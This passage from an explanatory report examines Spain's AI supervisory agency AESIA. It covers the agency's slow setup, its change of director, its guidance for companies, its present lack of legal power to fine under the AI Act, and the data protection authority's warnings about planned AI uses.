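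The AEPD's figures come from a budget request, so it had an obvious reason to estimate high. They were also based on a draft that gave it work on policing, most of which the government later moved to the judiciary council. The AEPD may therefore need much less than it requested. But even half of the 38 posts would be 19, the number AESIA tried to fill in its 2025 competition, and AESIA filled only 15.

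## What AESIA has done, and whether being first produced oversight

AESIA took about eighteen months to get a director, its first employees and an office. For nearly all of that time, the AI Act imposed no duties for it to enforce. Since the first bans took effect in 2025, the main obstacle to enforcement has been the missing Spanish law.

### From statute to working agency

| Date | Step | Months after the statute |
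|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2023 | Cabinet approves AESIA's statute | 0 |
| December 2023 | Government names the Governing Council | 3–4 |
| 12 June 2024 | Council appoints the first director, Ignasi Belda | almost 10 |
| February 2025 | Staff start work in A Coruña | about 18 |
| 11 March 2025 | Cabinet approves a first draft of the governance bill | over 18 |
| 7 January 2026 | Alberto Gago takes over as director | 28 |
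| 26 May 2026 | Cabinet approves the bill for parliament | 33 |

The government missed one of its own deadlines. AESIA's statute, in BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), came into force on 3 September 2023 and allowed three months to form the Governing Council, which had to appoint a director at its first session. In December, ESMARTCITY reported that the Council had members but still had to decide how to choose a director. The selection process opened on 8 April 2024, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda as Director-General* (2024). Belda was appointed in June, six months later than planned under the statute.

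The competition took only nine weeks, so most of the delay came before it opened. AESIA also changed president in those months, because Mayte Ledo replaced Carme Artigas as secretary of state. One benefit of the wait was that the Council could choose from an open competition, which it could hardly have held and concluded at its first session. ESMARTCITY reported that 106 people applied and that a committee of experts assessed their knowledge of AI, management skills, legal knowledge and ethical outlook.

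The director's late appointment delayed everything else. The Ministry for Digital Transformation (2024) announced on 18 June that recruitment of the other staff would start within weeks. UIC Barcelona, where Belda taught, expected the agency to start work after the summer, according to its notice *Dr Ignasi Belda, new director of the Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency*. The bans did not apply yet, so the delay did not leave companies unsupervised, but it gave AESIA less time to prepare.

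The delay to the bill has done more damage. The cabinet approved the first draft under an urgent procedure, as ESMARTCITY (2025) reported, and then took more than fourteen months to send a bill to parliament. AESIA cannot pass laws, so the government is responsible for this delay, but the two are not entirely separate. According to the Congreso de los Diputados text, the directorate that drafts Spain's AI rules belongs to the Secretariat of State, whose head presides over AESIA.

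### The change of director

Belda left after less than nineteen months. On 18 December 2025 the Governing Council approved his departure "a petición propia" (at his own request), effective 6 January 2026, according to BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026). The notice includes thanks to him but no further reason for his departure. At the same meeting, the members present voted unanimously to appoint Gago (BOE, 2026).

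Gago came from the department that AESIA is attached to. He had advised the secretary of state for four years and then run an office in the Secretariat, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025). He had also helped create AESIA. The announcement cites his deep knowledge of the Secretariat as a reason for choosing him and mentions no open competition like the one in 2024.

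His experience is useful for applying a new European law. He spent eight years at the European Commission, where he helped draft EU data legislation, and he took part in the AI Act negotiations during Spain's presidency of the EU Council. He is less of a technical specialist than Belda, a computer engineer with a doctorate in AI.

Nothing in these documents suggests that the ministry forced Belda out. But the person who would decide on sanctions now comes from the department whose influence worries AESIA's critics. The presidency has been even less stable because it comes with the job of secretary of state, and three secretaries of state have held it since December 2023.

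### Guidance, training and the sandbox

AESIA's most substantial output is its guidance for companies. The agency released 16 documents on 16 December 2025, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor. They include templates for risk management, outlines for technical documentation, advice on the sandbox and notes on conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale. AESIA warned that it might amend the documents once the EU had revised the Act.

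Because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, companies will have had the guides for almost two years before the first of those duties apply. That is an advantage of starting early, although there are no figures on how many companies use the guides or whether any have changed a system because of them.

The figures for training and outreach are harder to interpret. In its August 2025 account, AESIA reported more than a hundred events and over 12,000 "impacts" since it began work, but it did not define an impact, which could be a person attending a lecture or a view of a web page. It also promised a specific plan for AI literacy in the following months.

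The Secretariat of State ran the regulatory sandbox that is often cited in AESIA's favour. The ministry's December 2025 announcement says AESIA "collaborated" in the project, but doesn't give the number of participants or any results. The decree behind the sandbox dates from November 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, so the sandbox was designed to test compliance with the proposed Act. The governance bill would repeal that decree and have AESIA set up a new sandbox under the final Act.

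AESIA has also advised other countries. In September 2026 it received officials from Poland and Lithuania in A Coruña and explained how Spain was applying the AI Act and supporting companies. Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026) reported that the visit was part of a project the European Commission had chosen from more than 300 applications. esRadio's *La Aesia recibe en La Coruña a delegaciones de Polonia y Lituania* (2026) also presented the visit as AESIA sharing its experience, and credited news agencies for part of its report.

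The project is called *Improving the implementation of the AI Act in Poland, Lithuania and Spain*, so it is meant to improve Spain's own implementation, even though Spain also advises the other two countries. The visit shows that other administrations think they can learn from AESIA, most plausibly about guidance and organisation, since it has no experience of imposing penalties under the Act.

### Complaints, inspections and fines

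AESIA has a mailbox for queries from people and companies. By December 2025 it had received more than 500, according to the ministry. Neither the ministry nor AESIA said how many of these were complaints that someone had broken the law.

Belda gave the fullest description of AESIA's supervision in MAPFRE Global Risks' *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA* (2026), an interview in an insurer's magazine. He said the agency monitored the market continuously and used random checks to gauge how far companies complied. He said it also responded to claims that arrived through the mailbox, the European alert system or other public bodies. The magazine published the interview on 22 January and still called him the director, so he probably gave it before he left.

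This fits AESIA's August 2025 statement that it was already monitoring systems on the Spanish market that might be banned. Neither account gives a number of checks, a sector, a type of system or a finding. A random check could mean an engineer testing a product or an official reading a company's website. The claim that AESIA supervises is therefore plausible but impossible to verify.

AESIA does not appear to have announced any fine, or any order to withdraw or correct a system.

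The governance bill would make future work easier to follow, because AESIA would coordinate the publication of penalties imposed by all the Spanish supervisors, and the Commission would receive notice of each one. People who complained through AESIA would not automatically become parties to any penalty proceedings.

### What AESIA can sanction today

AESIA almost certainly cannot fine anyone under the AI Act yet, contrary to the report in El Plural. La Voz de Ibiza had earlier made the same claim as a prediction in *The Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency will start sanctioning in August 2025*.

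The power to punish has to come from an act of parliament, as the government accepts in the bill's explanatory text, published by the Congreso de los Diputados, and AESIA's statute is a decree. The mistake is understandable, because AESIA's institutional information lists among its functions the inspection, checking and sanction "previstas en la normativa europea" (provided for in European rules), and names the AI Act. The statute contains similar wording. But a function only describes the kind of work an agency exists to do, and doesn't give it the power to punish.

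Lawyers outside the ministry describe the bill the same way. ECIJA's *The Government approves the draft Organic Act on the responsible use*, a law firm's summary, says the bill gives the market surveillance authorities the power to impose sanctions. The AEPD's legal service likewise treated the draft as establishing the penalty system. Granting the power to impose sanctions would serve little purpose if AESIA already had it.

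It is unclear whether AESIA could order a company to stop using a banned system. The EU's bans apply directly in every member state, and AESIA's statute gives it the administrative powers it needs for its purposes. But AESIA wrote in August 2025 that it "will be designated" as a market surveillance authority, and the bill that would designate it is still before parliament. The bill also sets out when supervisors may provisionally restrict or withdraw a system, in some cases without first proving an offence. A company ordered to stop using a system today would have good grounds to challenge the order in court.

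For now, AESIA can safely monitor the market, advise companies, answer questions and pass cases to bodies with powers of their own. The labour inspectorate, consumer authorities and the AEPD can still punish a harmful use of AI if it breaks the laws they enforce.

The gap will have lasting effects because Article 25 of the Spanish constitution forbids penalties for conduct that was not an offence under the law in force at the time. A company that used a banned system in 2025 and stops before the new law takes effect will probably never pay a fine under the AI Act. If it continues, AESIA could fine it for what it does from then on.

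### The data protection authority's warnings

In the autumn of 2026, the AEPD published three warnings about planned AI systems. On 23 September it warned a company that wanted to use AI to analyse CVs, score candidates and possibly rank them, both for hiring and internal moves. According to the AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026), the company had told its staff about the tool but had apparently not started using it. The AEPD told the company to assess the risks, carry out a formal impact assessment if they were high, and explain clearly to candidates what the tool did.

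The AEPD then warned two town councils on 6 October. One planned video surveillance with facial detection or recognition. The other wanted software that could search for people by clothing, hair, sex or age group, or from a photograph. The AEPD (2026) told them that a technology's availability did not justify its use, and that each project needed a specific purpose and had to be necessary and proportionate.

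The AEPD issued all three warnings under data protection law, which allows it to act before an organisation starts to process personal data. AESIA has no equivalent legal basis. Under the bill it would supervise recruitment tools like the one in the first case, but the AI Act's duties for them do not apply until December 2027. The AEPD or the judiciary council would supervise most of the councils' facial recognition. The AEPD also has decades of enforcement experience, so its greater activity is poor evidence that AESIA has been passive.

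The comparison is more useful on transparency. The AEPD published the full text of each warning, so lawyers can examine its reasoning and other companies can learn from it. AESIA has published no comparable account of its monitoring of banned systems. Even without the power to fine, it could report how many systems it has examined, what kinds they were, and what problems it has found.

The AEPD's warnings are also a mild form of enforcement. None imposed a fine, and the AEPD's announcements do not indicate whether the company or the councils changed their plans. But the warnings show that a regulator can intervene while a project is still easy and inexpensive for a company to change.

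### The claim to be first

The government's claim that Spain was the first European country with an AI supervision agency is sound if it refers to creating a specialised body. The cabinet approved AESIA's statute almost a year before the AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Most countries have given the work to existing regulators.

AESIA was probably also early in hiring people specifically to supervise AI, as its first employees arrived in summer 2024. Hiring is harder to compare, because an existing regulator can move experienced inspectors to AI work without announcing a hiring competition.

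Spain is behind several countries in giving its supervisor legal powers. Denmark passed its law in May 2025, in time for the EU's August deadline. It gave the leading role to an existing body, the Agency for Digital Government, and provided for fines. Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, designated the national cybersecurity agency and the digital agency but left detailed rules on penalties to later decrees. Germany followed in July 2026. Spain created its supervisor before any of them but still has not formally given it that role. France and Ireland were also late.

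On enforcement, Spain has no first case to its name.

Supporters of the early start can point to other benefits. *Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), an article in *Revista Española de Control Externo*, argued that ethical AI would set Europe apart in the global market and that being a step ahead should become a strength. AESIA's guides fit that argument because they help companies comply before anyone can punish them. Its presence in Brussels also fits, as Spain sits on about twenty working groups with the maximum number of participants the EU allows.

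However, attendance is weak evidence of influence. The evidence would be stronger if AESIA or the ministry named a guideline or standard that Spanish experts had changed. The ban on sexual deepfakes, which the government says it proposed, is the clearest Spanish contribution to the recent changes in the Act, but the government could have proposed it without a supervisory agency.

Starting early also had a drawback, because the government had to design AESIA around a draft of the AI Act. According to the statute's preamble, each country would choose one "national supervisory authority" to apply the Act, coordinate the work and represent the country in Europe. The final Act instead lets countries divide that work, as Spain's bill does, so the statute is already partly out of date.
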